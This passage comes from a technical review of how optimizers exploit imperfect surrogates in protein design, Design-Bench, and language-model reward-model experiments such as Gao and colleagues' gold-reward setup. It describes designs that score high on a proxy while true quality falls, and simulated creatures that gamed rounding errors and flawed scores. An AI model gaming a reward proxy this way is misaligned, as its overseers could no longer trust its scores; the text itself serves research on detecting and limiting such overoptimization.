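Stanton and colleagues also guarantee that a perfect sequence exists by drawing one feasible string of c × k letters and cutting it into motifs. A letter may always follow itself, so repeated letters can fill the gaps. Here the string ABBC gives the motifs AB and BC, and AABBCC is a solution. Each random seed produces a new function, so researchers can tune a method on some functions and test it on others.

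Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, add an option to make the landscape harder to optimize by passing each motif score h through the function ah³ − ah² + h. With a = 4 and a four-letter motif, one, two, three and four correct letters score about 0.06, 0, 0.19 and 1, so the second correct letter cancels the gain from the first. They left a at 0 in their experiments because the problems were already hard enough.

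### NK landscapes

An older family gives direct control over ruggedness. In the NK model, which *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* dates to work by Stuart Kauffman in 1987, a sequence has N positions and its fitness is the average of N contributions:

F(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ(gᵢ; K other positions)

Each contribution is a random number that depends on the letter at position i and the letters at K other positions. With K = 0, the positions contribute independently and the landscape has a single peak. With K = N − 1, changing one letter replaces every contribution with a new random number, so neighbouring sequences have unrelated fitness. A sequence of ten binary letters then has a one in eleven chance of being fitter than all ten of its neighbours, so about 93 of the 1,024 possible sequences are local peaks.

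Neither extreme is much use for studying overoptimization. At K = 0, a linear surrogate with enough clean data is exact, so the search has no error to exploit. At K = N − 1, the measured sequences carry no information about the others, so the surrogate cannot guide the search to higher true scores. The true score can rise and then fall only on a landscape between these extremes. Real landscapes seem to lie towards the smooth end. *How far can you go?* cites an exhaustive study of short DNA strands that was consistent with K below 1, and estimates of K from 1 to 3 for protein folding.

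*The NK Landscape as a Versatile Benchmark* (Mater, Sandhu and Jackson, 2020) proposed the NK model as a test for machine learning in protein engineering. *Navigating and Smoothing Complex Protein Fitness Landscapes for Generative Design* (Jackson, 2026) reports that ruggedness severely limits how far standard models extrapolate beyond their training data. K sets how rugged the landscape is, so it is a natural way to control the severity of a surrogate's errors. Unlike Ehrlich functions, NK landscapes have no infeasible sequences, and their construction does not reveal the best possible score, so a researcher who wants to know how far a search fell short has to find the optimum separately.

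### Most experiments so far query the true function

Stanton and colleagues tested their functions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best sequences in a population, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. They ran 32 trials per setting with a population of one million. More motifs and longer motifs made the problem harder, as expected, but q had the largest effect. On sequences of 256 letters with four motifs of eight letters each, performance dropped markedly from q = 8 to q = 4 and collapsed at q = 2.

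At q = 2, the score of a motif changes only with every fourth correct letter, so the next improvement may be four specific edits away. The algorithm changes one or two letters at a time on average. With a 20-letter alphabet, a particular set of four edits appears in roughly one mutant in 700 trillion. Stanton and colleagues then tried 512 settings of the algorithm on the q = 4 version, which used more than 200 billion evaluations. The best setting mutated more aggressively and did better on most seeds, but most of its evaluations were wasted on infeasible sequences, and on some seeds it barely helped. The hardest instances remained unsolved after 500 million evaluations.

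These results concern the difficulty of search. The genetic algorithm uses the true score of every candidate, so it has no surrogate to overoptimize.

Chen and colleagues used the functions to test language models as optimizers. In January 2025 they gave OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking a full description of a function that scores 32-letter sequences on four motifs of four letters each. In eight attempts, Gemini found a perfect sequence and o1 reached 0.0625, the score for completing half of every motif. Most of the answers were infeasible or close to worthless. Both models are long out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

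The main experiment trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, for up to ten rounds. In each round the model learned from scored sequences, proposed improved ones and ranked them by the likelihood it assigned to each. The program then computed true scores for 2,000 of the top-ranked proposals and added them to the training data. With the best of three training methods, the language model beat LaMBO-2, a specialized optimizer with 314,000 parameters, on the 32-letter function. LaMBO-2 won on a 128-letter function with the same number and length of motifs. On one easier and one harder function, all the methods did about equally well.

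One part of this experiment bears on overoptimization. Between rounds of true scoring, the model's likelihood serves as a proxy, which Chen and colleagues could check against the true scores. For two of the training methods, likelihood and true improvement were inversely correlated once likelihood exceeded 0.7, so selecting harder on likelihood in that range would pick worse sequences. The third method, direct preference optimization, produced more infeasible sequences as the rounds went on and sometimes too few distinct ones to continue. However, Chen and colleagues did not vary the selection pressure while holding the model fixed, and new true scores corrected the model after every round.

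Later studies follow the same pattern. *Variational Search Distributions* (2024) tests its method on Ehrlich functions of 15, 32 and 64 letters over several rounds of measurement. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these functions to test a limit on infeasible proposals. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) reports a method that, on 256-letter sequences with four eight-letter motifs, beat LaMBO-2 on 19 of 20 seeds and tied on the other. A surrogate guides that method's search, but it too receives true scores as the search proceeds.

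These studies mostly plot the best true score found so far, which can never go down, so the plots would hide overoptimization if it occurred. If a search found a good sequence early and then spent its remaining budget on worthless ones, its curve would rise and then stay flat.

### Studies that control the surrogate's error

Sinai, Slocum and colleagues (2020), in *AdaLead*, came closer to the experiment that overoptimization requires. They wanted to compare search methods without the results depending on how well someone had trained the surrogate, so they built an artificial one by mixing the true score φ with noise ε:

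φ′ = αᵈφ + (1 − αᵈ)ε

Here d is the number of edits between a sequence and the nearest measured one, and α sets the surrogate's quality, from pure noise at α = 0 to perfect at α = 1. With α = 0.9, the true score has a weight of 90% one edit away from the data and 35% ten edits away.

In one task, methods designed 14-letter RNA sequences to bind to a hidden target. The landscape has 353 peaks with a score above 0.75. Each method could query the true score 1,000 times and the surrogate 20 times as often. AdaLead, a greedy evolutionary method, found an average of 12.8 peaks with a perfect surrogate, 3.8 with an ensemble of three trained neural networks and 0.5 with pure noise. DyNA-PPO, a method based on reinforcement learning, found 9.2, 1.6 and 0.3 with the same surrogates. AdaLead found more peaks at every level of surrogate quality, and a ranking needs this kind of stability before it is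 applied to another problem.

The true scores here came from a folding simulator, but the mixing formula works with any computable truth. Subtracting φ from both sides gives the error that it plants:

φ′ − φ = (1 − αᵈ)(ε − φ)

At a given distance, the error tends to be higher for poor sequences than for good ones. The surrogate therefore has both the loss of accuracy away from the data and the dependence on quality that theory requires. Sinai and colleagues drew the noise from an exponential distribution, so it does not have a heavy tail. The surrogate's main defect as a model of a neural network is that neighbouring sequences get independent noise. A network's errors usually extend over whole regions, so a search can climb a false slope, whereas independent noise produces only isolated scores that are too high by chance. Sinai and colleagues also obtained true scores in ten batches and recorded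 the best result so far, so their experiment could not show a decline.

A surrogate can also be almost perfect and still be dangerous. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model that nearly always gives a good output, with a true score of 0, and with probability ε gives one of K bad outputs, with a true score of −1. The surrogate scores the good output correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score γ. Optimization multiplies the probability of each output by e raised to β times its surrogate score and rescales the total to 1, so β measures the optimization pressure exactly. The share of bad outputs becomes

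ε·e^{βγ} / (1 − ε + ε·e^{βγ})

Let ε be 0.001 and γ be 1. The surrogate's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is 0.004, and a sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Yet the share of bad outputs rises to 2% at β = 3, 13% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

Collecting more labels on ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to prevent overoptimization. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs and each label corrects the surrogate only for the output it describes. A theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that even 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs would very probably leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. About 20,000 would suffice if the labelled outputs came from a distribution weighted towards those that optimization might favour. The assumption that corrections never generalize is extreme, since a real reward model would learn something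 about similar outputs.

### An overoptimization experiment, step by step

No published study appears to have fit a surrogate to fixed data from an Ehrlich function, then optimized the surrogate increasingly hard without new measurements while tracking the true score. The three-letter function above, with q = 2, is small enough to do this experiment by hand.

Suppose the dataset contains five sequences. AAAAAA and CCCCCC score 0, AAACCC and CCCCCB score 0.25, and AABBBB scores 0.5. The surrogate is a straight line fitted to predict the score from the number of Bs. It predicts about 0.10 plus 0.10 for each B, and is off by at most 0.15 on the data. The search starts from AAACCC and changes one letter at a time to raise the prediction.

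| Edits | Sequence | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AAACCC | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | AAABCC | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | AABBCC | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | ABBBCC | 0.41 | 1 |
| 4 | ABBBBC | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | ABBBBB | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 6 | BBBBBB | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The surrogate correctly links B to a higher score, since both motifs contain a B, but it doesn't capture that they also need an A and a C. The true score peaks after one edit and ends where it began, while the prediction climbs to 0.72. Changing any letter to B raises the prediction by the same amount, so the path depends on chance. If the search changes the first letter first, giving BAACCC, the true score stays at 0.25, but every path ends at BBBBBB.

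A full-scale version would go as follows.

1. Generate perhaps 20 functions from different seeds, and set some aside for tuning.
2. Sample feasible sequences and keep only those below a chosen true score, such as 0.3. Chen and colleagues took their starting data from ten rounds of a genetic algorithm, which resembles the record of an earlier project. The value of q needs care here. At q = 1 every feasible sequence scores 0 or 1, so a low-scoring dataset contains nothing but zeros and the surrogate has nothing to learn.
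3. Fit the surrogate and measure its error on held-out data. A regression cannot use minus infinity as a target, so the researcher must either leave out infeasible sequences or give them a finite score. Chen and colleagues gave them 0.
4. Optimize the surrogate at increasing pressure, for example by letting the number of edits grow or by doubling n in best-of-n. Kim and colleagues note that choosing the number of steps is difficult in offline design because the true function is out of reach. Here the experimenter can try the whole range.
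5. At every level, record the predicted and true scores of the sequences that the surrogate currently ranks highest, along with their distance from the data and the share that is infeasible. The true scores must not influence the search. The average over a batch matters as well as its best member.
6. Find the pressure at which the true score peaks, the loss between the peak and the end, and the final gap between prediction and truth. The highest point of a single noisy curve is partly luck, so it is safer to average over seeds before looking for the peak.
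7. Repeat with new functions, datasets, networks and search seeds, and then with other kinds of error.

The experiment needs 3.2 million true scores, based on 20 functions, five datasets per function, five networks per dataset, 50 levels of pressure per network and 128 sequences per level. Stanton and colleagues could reproduce runs of 500 million evaluations in minutes on a single graphics processor. Training the 500 networks would take far more compute than calculating the true scores.

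### What each control isolates

A curve might fall because the search moved outside the region covered by the data, because the dataset was noisy, or because the sequences became infeasible. Researchers cannot tell which from the curve alone, but they can vary these factors one at a time because the true objective is a formula.

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Search the true function with the same optimizer | Weakness of the search, with no surrogate involved |
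| Make the same number of random edits | Damage from moving away from the data, without selection for a high prediction |
| Score feasible sequences separately | Errors about quality, apart from broken constraints |
| Add data from the same low-scoring range | Errors that come from too few samples |
| Add a few high-scoring sequences | Errors that come from a missing region |
| Add noise to the recorded scores | Errors of measurement |
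| Train on all motifs but one | Errors from an omitted feature |
| Overrate one rare pattern | Errors that ordinary samples miss |

The comparison with random edits is necessary because most edits to a good sequence make it worse, so some decline would occur even if the surrogate were irrelevant. Only the difference between the two curves measures how much selection adds to the decline.

The formula also lets researchers compare the surrogate's held-out error with its error on the sequences the search visits, which Qian and colleagues consider critical. Two surrogates with the same held-out error can have very different peaks.

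Leaving out a motif creates the conflict that theory requires only if the motifs compete for positions, which happens when the sequence is barely longer than the motifs combined. In a long sequence, the search may complete the included motifs without changing the omitted one, and the score does not suffer. When motifs do compete, the penalty is severe because the motif scores are multiplied, so the whole score is zero if the omitted motif's score falls to zero.

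### What artificial landscapes fail to exercise in deep networks

On a smooth landscape, a deep network can fit the truth closely from modest data, which leaves a mitigation almost nothing to correct.

Ehrlich functions are harder, but they are hard in a very regular way. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along a sequence, and many such networks then keep each detector's strongest response, which is nearly the formula for h_q. With enough data, a network of this type might recover the motifs and stop making errors while a different architecture with the same held-out accuracy kept making them. A researcher would therefore have to repeat an experiment with several architectures before attributing its result to a mitigation. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their functions treat all the letters of a motif as equally important, which does not entirely match the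 biological evidence.

The letters have no meaning outside the function, so pretraining helps little. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, since no language model can have memorized the answers. It also removes a source of error in reward models, which may rely on features that their pretrained language model already represents, such as length or a confident tone. A surrogate trained from scratch on random motifs inherits no such features. The errors of pretrained models can follow strong patterns. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) applied Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, to 155 landscapes and found that its accuracy varied greatly. Half of the landscape features examined, which include measures of epistasis, correlated with accuracy at more than 0.6 in absolute value.

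An Ehrlich function also follows the same rules everywhere. A motif is worth as much fifty edits away from the data as it is close to the data, and the only abrupt change comes from forbidden pairs, which a network might infer from their absence in the data. Real proteins may not follow the same rules everywhere. *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* studies networks trained on variants of a small binding protein, GB1, with two mutations each. Only measurements of real sequences can show how far such networks can extrapolate before their designs fail.

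## Lookup tables, simulators and learned judges as the truth

*Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* reports experiments in which researchers made and tested thousands of proteins designed by neural networks, at increasing distances from the GB1 variants in the training data. Simpler networks did best close to the data, where their designs bound the target strongly. Convolutional networks could go much further and still design proteins that folded, but these no longer bound the target, even though binding was the property that the training data recorded and the search was meant to improve.

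Few groups can afford to repeat such an experiment for every penalty and optimizer they want to compare. Most use a benchmark whose oracle scores new designs within seconds or minutes. The standard one is still Design-Bench, which Trabucco and colleagues released in 2022 with eight tasks. In Design-Bench, "ground truth" refers to several very different things.

| Task | Object of the design | Designs on record | Given to the program | Size of a design | Source of the final score |
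|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA that binds a certain protein | 65,536 | 32,898 | 8 letters | Table of measurements |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA that binds a certain protein | 1,048,576 | 50,000 | 10 letters | Table of measurements |
| Ant | Body of a four-legged robot | 25,009 | 10,004 | 60 numbers | Physics simulator |
| D'Kitty | Body of another four-legged robot | 25,009 | 10,004 | 56 numbers | Physics simulator |
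| Hopper | Controller of a hopping robot | 3,200 | 3,200 | 5,126 numbers | Physics simulator |
| NAS | Layout of an image classifier | 2,440 | 1,771 | 64 choices | Training the classifier |
| Superconductor | Chemical formula | 21,263 | 17,010 | 86 numbers | Random forest |
| ChEMBL | Small molecule | 1,093 | about 550 | 31 symbols | Random forest |

A random forest is a learned model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In most tasks the benchmark withholds the best known designs, so that a program can find better designs than those it is given. Trabucco and colleagues write that they withheld the top 40% of the robot bodies. But Qian and colleagues list 10,004 bodies, which is 40% of the total, so the software apparently withholds the top 60%.

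In a study of overoptimization, it is most important that the same source score both the dataset and the new designs. Any gap between a surrogate's prediction and the final score is then the surrogate's error plus any noise in the source. The tables, the simulators and NAS were all meant to work this way. In Superconductor and ChEMBL, the dataset contains laboratory measurements but the final score comes from a random forest, so the gap combines the errors of the surrogate and the forest.

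### Complete tables of measurements

The TF Bind tasks use data from a laboratory survey of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. The survey covers every possible eight-letter DNA sequence, so the oracle simply looks up the answer. The table contains some measurement noise, but the same noise is in the dataset.

The drawback is size. A table of every 20-letter sequence would need about a trillion measurements, and most proteins and genes are far longer than that. Even the TF Bind 8 table is smaller than it looks. DNA is double-stranded, so a sequence and its reverse complement are the same molecule, which leaves about 33,000 distinct ones. (Trabucco and colleagues give the total as 65,792 rather than 65,536. The extra 256 is exactly the number of sequences that equal their own reverse complement, so their file probably lists those twice.)

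Good designs are easy to find in a small search space. The program receives the worse half of the TF Bind 8 table, so a sequence picked at random has an even chance of beating everything in the dataset. A batch of 128 random sequences has a 72% chance of including one from the top 1%. Trabucco and colleagues rescale scores so that 0 is the worst design on record and 1 is the best. On this scale, plain gradient ascent reached 0.977 in 2022. In September 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods, and gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates still had the highest mean score, 0.985.

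Kim and colleagues criticize both TF Bind tasks as so constrained that simple gradient ascent does impressively well. This criticism fits TF Bind 8 better than TF Bind 10. In the 2026 comparison, gradient ascent scores about 0.65 on TF Bind 10 and no method exceeds 0.674, so the task is far from solved, although the methods are hard to tell apart on it.

A more serious limitation of TF Bind 8 for research on overoptimization is that a search cannot leave the set of valid designs, since every string of eight letters is a real piece of DNA. Sinai and Kelsic (2020), in *A primer on model-guided exploration of fitness landscapes for biological sequence design*, warn against testing only on landscapes that slope towards something better everywhere, because a search can recover from a bad step almost anywhere on them. Many real landscapes are mostly "swampland", where nothing works. They cite an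 experiment on random RNA molecules in which roughly one in 10¹⁴ could do the required job. A penalty on unfamiliar designs would have little to prevent on TF Bind 8, so a researcher who tested it only there might conclude that it was useless.

### Physics simulators

Simulators can score designs in spaces far too large for a table. For Ant and D'Kitty, the oracle builds each proposed body in the MuJoCo physics simulator, runs it for 100 time steps and averages 16 trials. The Ant score is forward speed plus a survival bonus, minus penalties for effort and contact forces.

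These tasks give a clear case of overoptimization. Trabucco and colleagues started gradient ascent from the 128 best designs in the dataset and took 200 steps. The best Ant body in the dataset scores 0.565, but the best of the 128 bodies after the search scored only 0.293 on average, so returning the starting points unchanged would have given a better result. On D'Kitty, the best score fell slightly, from 0.884 to 0.874, while the median body ended at 0.509.

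Simulators also have flaws, and optimizers exploit them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolved programs and virtual creatures. In one, simulated swimmers gained speed by twitching parts of their bodies so quickly that rounding errors in the physics gave them free energy. In another, creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast gait grew into tall towers and fell over. The physics was correct in the second case, but the score was flawed because it rewarded speed over a short time. A high Ant score could come from either kind of trick or from a good gait, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

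Such flaws matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to build the robot, but much less to someone studying a surrogate's errors. If the same simulator scored the dataset and scores the new designs, free energy from rounding errors is part of the true objective. A body that exploits it succeeds by the benchmark's definition, and the surrogate's prediction of a high score is correct, so the exploit is not evidence that a mitigation has failed. To study exploitation of both the surrogate and the simulator, a researcher would need a second, more accurate simulator as the truth.

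The "exact oracle" in Design-Bench's robot tasks is less exact than the label suggests, because it measures how well a body performs with one particular learned controller. The controller is a neural network that takes the body's shape as an input. Trabucco and colleagues trained it on bodies close to the default design, with random changes of about 3% of the range for Ant and 1% for D'Kitty. They then built the datasets from starting bodies with larger random changes, apparently 7.5% and 10% on the same scale. An unusual body may therefore score badly because the controller cannot handle it, even if a better controller could make it run fast. The objective is still a fixed function, but scores fall away from the default body for reasons unrelated to mechanics, which may favour methods that stay close to familiar designs.

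Hopper has a worse problem, which is that its oracle disagrees with the recorded scores. Each design is a set of 5,126 weights for a small network that makes a one-legged robot hop, and each recorded score comes from a single run. *ExPT* (2023), a paper on design from very few examples, excludes the task because of this disagreement, with the oracle giving mostly low values to the designs in the dataset. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) describes the mismatch as a known bug and adds that the oracle's scores for the ten best controllers vary from run to run. A surrogate trained on the Hopper records therefore learns a different function from the one used to score its designs. This makes it hard to interpret results from 2022 in which some methods appeared to reach up to twice the best recorded score.

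Simulators can score the same designs under a new objective, but this advantage has received little use. *ExPT* created new tasks by running the recorded robot bodies through the simulator again with a different objective, such as moving sideways or saving energy. A researcher could use the same technique to deliberately leave a feature out of what the surrogate learns. The surrogate would learn from forward speed alone, while the true objective would also count energy. The researcher could then use the simulator to measure how much extra energy the optimized designs use to gain speed.

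### Training real networks

In the neural architecture search (NAS) task, the program chooses a filter size and an activation function for each of 32 layers in an image classifier. The oracle builds the classifier, trains it for 20 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and measures its accuracy on test images. Of all the tasks, this one comes closest to a real experiment, because the oracle tests the designed object itself. But the score is still a proxy for what an engineer would want. The networks in the dataset reach 59% to 64% accuracy after their short training, far below what good networks achieve on these images, and the layout that learns fastest may not be the best after longer training.

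Kim and colleagues point out that randomness in training adds noise to the score. The main obstacle, however, is compute. Scoring one method under the benchmark's rules requires training 1,024 networks, so recent comparisons often leave out NAS.

### Learned oracles

Synthesizing a new superconductor each time a program proposes one is impractical, so for problems like this Trabucco and colleagues use a learned model to score designs. They argue that this model is more trustworthy than a surrogate because it is trained on the full dataset, including the good designs withheld from the program, and because experts chose its form. They accept that this makes the benchmark less realistic. Of the 20 scientific design tasks that Kim and colleagues list, 12 use a learned model as the oracle.

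A learned oracle is itself a proxy. If a design gets a high score from both the surrogate and the oracle, it may be good, or both models may overrate it. How likely this is depends on how far they share their errors. Suppose the true quality X, the surrogate's error and the oracle's error are all normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that X is independent of both errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors. Among designs to which the surrogate gives a score p,

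expected true quality = p/2

expected oracle score = p(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0, the oracle's scores are correct on average, even though it is no more accurate than the surrogate. With ρ = 0.8, designs with a surrogate score of 4 have an expected oracle score of 3.6 and an expected true quality of 2. Optimization would appear to have worked almost perfectly on the benchmark, although half of the predicted gain was false. Some correlation is likely in Design-Bench, because the surrogate's training data are a subset of the oracle's.

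Researchers usually check an oracle by its accuracy on held-out records. The Superconductor forest ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 means a perfect ordering. But *ExPT* plots the recorded scores against the oracle's predictions, finds only a weak correlation and drops the task. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the software differs from the model in the paper. Even the 0.92 correlation was measured only for materials that people have made. The search can propose any list of 86 numbers, including formulas that no chemist could produce, and the forest will return a temperature for each.

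A forest also cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, because it averages recorded values. This prevents absurdly high scores, but a material that truly exceeded that highest value could not score above it either. ChEMBL has a weaker oracle, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on held-out molecules. Trabucco and colleagues chose its laboratory test partly because models for most other tests in the database stayed below 0.5.

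Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested how changing only the oracle affects a ranking of design methods. They used two tasks that Trabucco and colleagues had considered and left out of Design-Bench. One is to make green fluorescent protein (GFP) brighter. The other is to improve a 50-letter stretch of DNA, called a UTR, that affects how much protein a gene produces. They retrained the standard oracle with five random seeds and ranked 12 methods under each version. On GFP, three different methods came first depending on the seed.

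Near-ties may explain part of this. In Trabucco and colleagues' GFP results, eight of ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, and a tiny change in the oracle is enough to reorder scores that close. Near-ties less easily explain the change in rankings when Surana and colleagues changed the oracle's architecture. A Bayesian optimization method that came last of 12 under the Design-Bench oracle came second under an oracle built on ESM-1b, a pretrained protein model.

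The oracle for the UTR task makes an error that a search could exploit. It gives scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made up entirely of the letter A or entirely of T, although the highest measured score in the dataset is 0.73. BootGen ranked first on this task under all five seeds, but fewer than 30% of its sequences fell within the dataset's normal range on simple checks such as the balance of letters and the length of repeats. The sequences outside that range may still be good, but the oracle had little basis for scoring them.

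Surana and colleagues also compared an oracle of this type with real measurements. They trained it on 1% of the TF Bind 8 table, about 655 sequences, and checked its predictions against the other 99%. The errors were largest for the very best and very worst sequences. Since an optimizer looks for the very best, a learned oracle is least reliable where the benchmark uses it. The experiment can't show how accurate such an oracle is on designs that an optimizer selected, because they tested it on the rest of the table rather than on the output of a search. Testing it on the output of a search would take little extra work and would give a direct estimate of ρ.

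Sinai and Kelsic gave a similar warning four years earlier. They write that learned oracles can behave pathologically outside their training data, so a method may look good because it is "a good optimizer for the model". They recommend an oracle that behaves consistently over the whole space. Where none exists, they advise at least using different kinds of model for the surrogate and the oracle. Superconductor and ChEMBL meet this condition when the surrogate is a neural network, since their oracles are forests. Different kinds of model will share fewer quirks, but they can still share errors that come from the data.

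*On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) separates the two sources of error by splitting the known molecules into two halves and training three models. The search optimizes the score from a model trained on one half. One control model is trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a second control model is trained on the other half. If the optimized score rises above the same-data control's score, the search is exploiting quirks of one trained model. If the same-data control's score rises above the second control's score, the search is exploiting quirks of the data. In the paper's experiments, the optimized score rose above both control scores as the search went on.

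This test can reveal overoptimization when no true objective is available. Disagreement between the models is good evidence that something is wrong, but agreement doesn't rule out overoptimization, because both halves of the data may lack the same kind of molecule.

Researchers can also make a learned oracle exact by discarding the laboratory scores and using the forest to label both the dataset and the final designs. The forest would then be the true objective by definition, and any gap between surrogate and oracle would be the surrogate's error. Results on this task would not be reliable evidence about superconductors, and its landscape would consist of the flat steps that decision trees produce. But the task would measure overoptimization as exactly as one whose objective is a formula. Experiments with a gold reward model work the same way, because the gold model also labels the comparisons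 that train the proxy.

### Counting the best of 128

Design-Bench mainly reports the score of the best of 128 designs, averaged over eight independent runs. This metric suits a laboratory that can test a whole batch and needs only one success, but it measures overoptimization poorly. If each design independently has a 5% chance of being good, a batch of 128 contains at least one good design 99.9% of the time. A mitigation that raised the share of good designs from 5% to 95% would therefore hardly change the reported score.

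Trabucco and colleagues also report the median design in an appendix, and the difference can be very large. CMA-ES, in the table below, is an older algorithm that draws designs from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the designs with the highest surrogate scores.

| Task and method | Best in dataset | Best of 128 | Median of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, CMA-ES | 0.565 | 1.214 | −0.045 |
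| Ant, Bayesian optimization | 0.565 | 0.819 | 0.567 |
| Ant, gradient ascent | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty, gradient ascent | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| TF Bind 8, gradient ascent | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| Superconductor, gradient ascent | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |

CMA-ES is the best method on Ant by the headline measure, since its top body beats all 25,009 on record. Its median body has a negative score, so it did worse than the worst body on record. These failures had high surrogate scores. Bayesian optimization has a lower headline score, but its median body is about as good as the best in the dataset. The median is more relevant for applying the results to reward models, because a chatbot usually gives its user one answer.

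The Superconductor row looks much better than the Ant and D'Kitty rows, with a median close to the maximum and well above the dataset's best. Gradient ascent may really work better on this task, but we would expect the same result if the forest shared some of the surrogate's errors. The benchmark offers no way to tell which explanation is right.

The 2022 figures are worth checking before reuse. The published tables list a best Ant score of 0.445 for the method MINs but a median of 0.618, which is impossible because a median can't be higher than the best score. The MINs entries for three tasks are the same as another method's, so this is probably a copying error. Qian and colleagues report a best Ant score of 0.906 for MINs.

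### How well the benchmark separates methods

Trabucco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that CMA-ES was competitive with several much more sophisticated methods on four of the eight tasks. Plain gradient ascent was also competitive on four. They suggest that the newer methods' generative models, which are meant to keep designs realistic, may be unnecessary on many tasks. The result could equally mean that the tasks lack the difficulties those methods address. TF Bind 8, for example, has no unrealistic designs to avoid.

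Noise is another reason for the small differences. CMA-ES beat the next best method on Ant by 0.27, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.732 over eight runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.26, so the lead could easily have been luck. Small implementation choices matter too. Gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on Hopper when Trabucco and colleagues ran it without first rescaling the designs and scores. They also fixed the number of gradient steps at 200 because they had no way to choose it from the data, although this number determines how far the search overoptimizes.

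The 2026 comparison by Qian and colleagues covers 25 methods on the five tasks that recent studies still use (Ant, D'Kitty, Superconductor and the two TF Bind tasks). Their own method has the best average rank, 3.1, compared with 12.2 for CMA-ES. Newer methods are therefore better overall, but the ranks exaggerate some of the differences. On TF Bind 10, 22 of the 25 methods score between 0.611 and 0.674. Plain gradient ascent trails the best method on that task by 0.028, about 1.4 standard errors.

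A ranking of methods on one problem may not carry over to another. CMA-ES has the highest mean of all 25 methods on Ant, at 1.712, with a lead of nearly three standard errors, but it comes 23rd on D'Kitty. Both tasks involve designing the body of a four-legged robot, with about the same number of dimensions and the same simulator and amount of data. If the order of methods can change this much between two robots, a single design task is poor evidence about the order for reward models. Part of the reversal may come from the headline measure, since CMA-ES owes its Ant score to a few exceptional bodies. In the 2022 results, its median body did badly on Ant and reached only 0.684 on D'Kitty, well below the best in the dataset. CMA-ES therefore fails on both robots when judged by the median, so the choice of measure can decide whether a finding appears to carry over.

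Kim and colleagues complain that current benchmarks do not show whether an improvement comes from a better surrogate, a better search or chance. Someone testing a mitigation needs to know which. A penalty that improves the final score may have corrected the surrogate's errors, or it may only have slowed the search so that 200 steps did less damage. The natural comparison would be to stop the unpenalized search earlier, which requires true scores from the middle of the search.

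### Scores along the whole search

SOO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, addresses part of this problem. According to Kim and colleagues, its stability measure uses every intermediate design as well as the final one to assess how consistently a method's designs score above the best design in the dataset.

Suppose the best design in the dataset scores 0.5, and an experimenter checks two methods at four points during the search. The first scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The second is less stable and scores 0.7, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1. The second method reaches the higher peak score. Its final score is lower than the first method's, but would have been higher if the experimenter had stopped at the second check. The first method beats the best design in the dataset at all four checks and the second at only two, and this comparison depends much less on when the experimenter stops.

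The measure still misses some overoptimization. A method that climbs to 0.95 and then falls to 0.6 loses most of its gain but stays above the dataset's best throughout.

Several SOO-Bench tasks have a true objective that a computer can calculate. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses four of them, all about spacecraft trajectories. In one, a design is a list of 22 numbers that describe a flight to Saturn, and the aim is to minimize the total change in velocity, which largely determines how much fuel the mission needs. Tasks like this have large search spaces and no learned oracle.

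Qian and colleagues also wanted to examine whole searches, but thought Design-Bench's evaluations required too much computation. They instead used two standard mathematical test functions, Rastrigin and Rosenbrock, in 5 to 20 dimensions, so they could score every point that a method visited. They sampled 50,000 points from each function and removed the best 40%.

The computation needed varies greatly with the source of the true scores. Scoring every design at every step of gradient ascent under Design-Bench's rules, with 200 steps, 128 designs and eight runs, requires 204,800 true scores. For TF Bind 8, these are table lookups that take a moment. Ant needs about 330 million simulated time steps, which is substantial but feasible. NAS would require training 204,800 networks.

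## Language-model experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

The main alternative to design testbeds is to study overoptimization in language models, with a large reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues developed this method in 2022, and nearly all later work has adopted it, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

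### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now many generations old. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had earlier trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had four steps.

1. A policy that had already learned from human-written answers generated pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served only for validation.
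3. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
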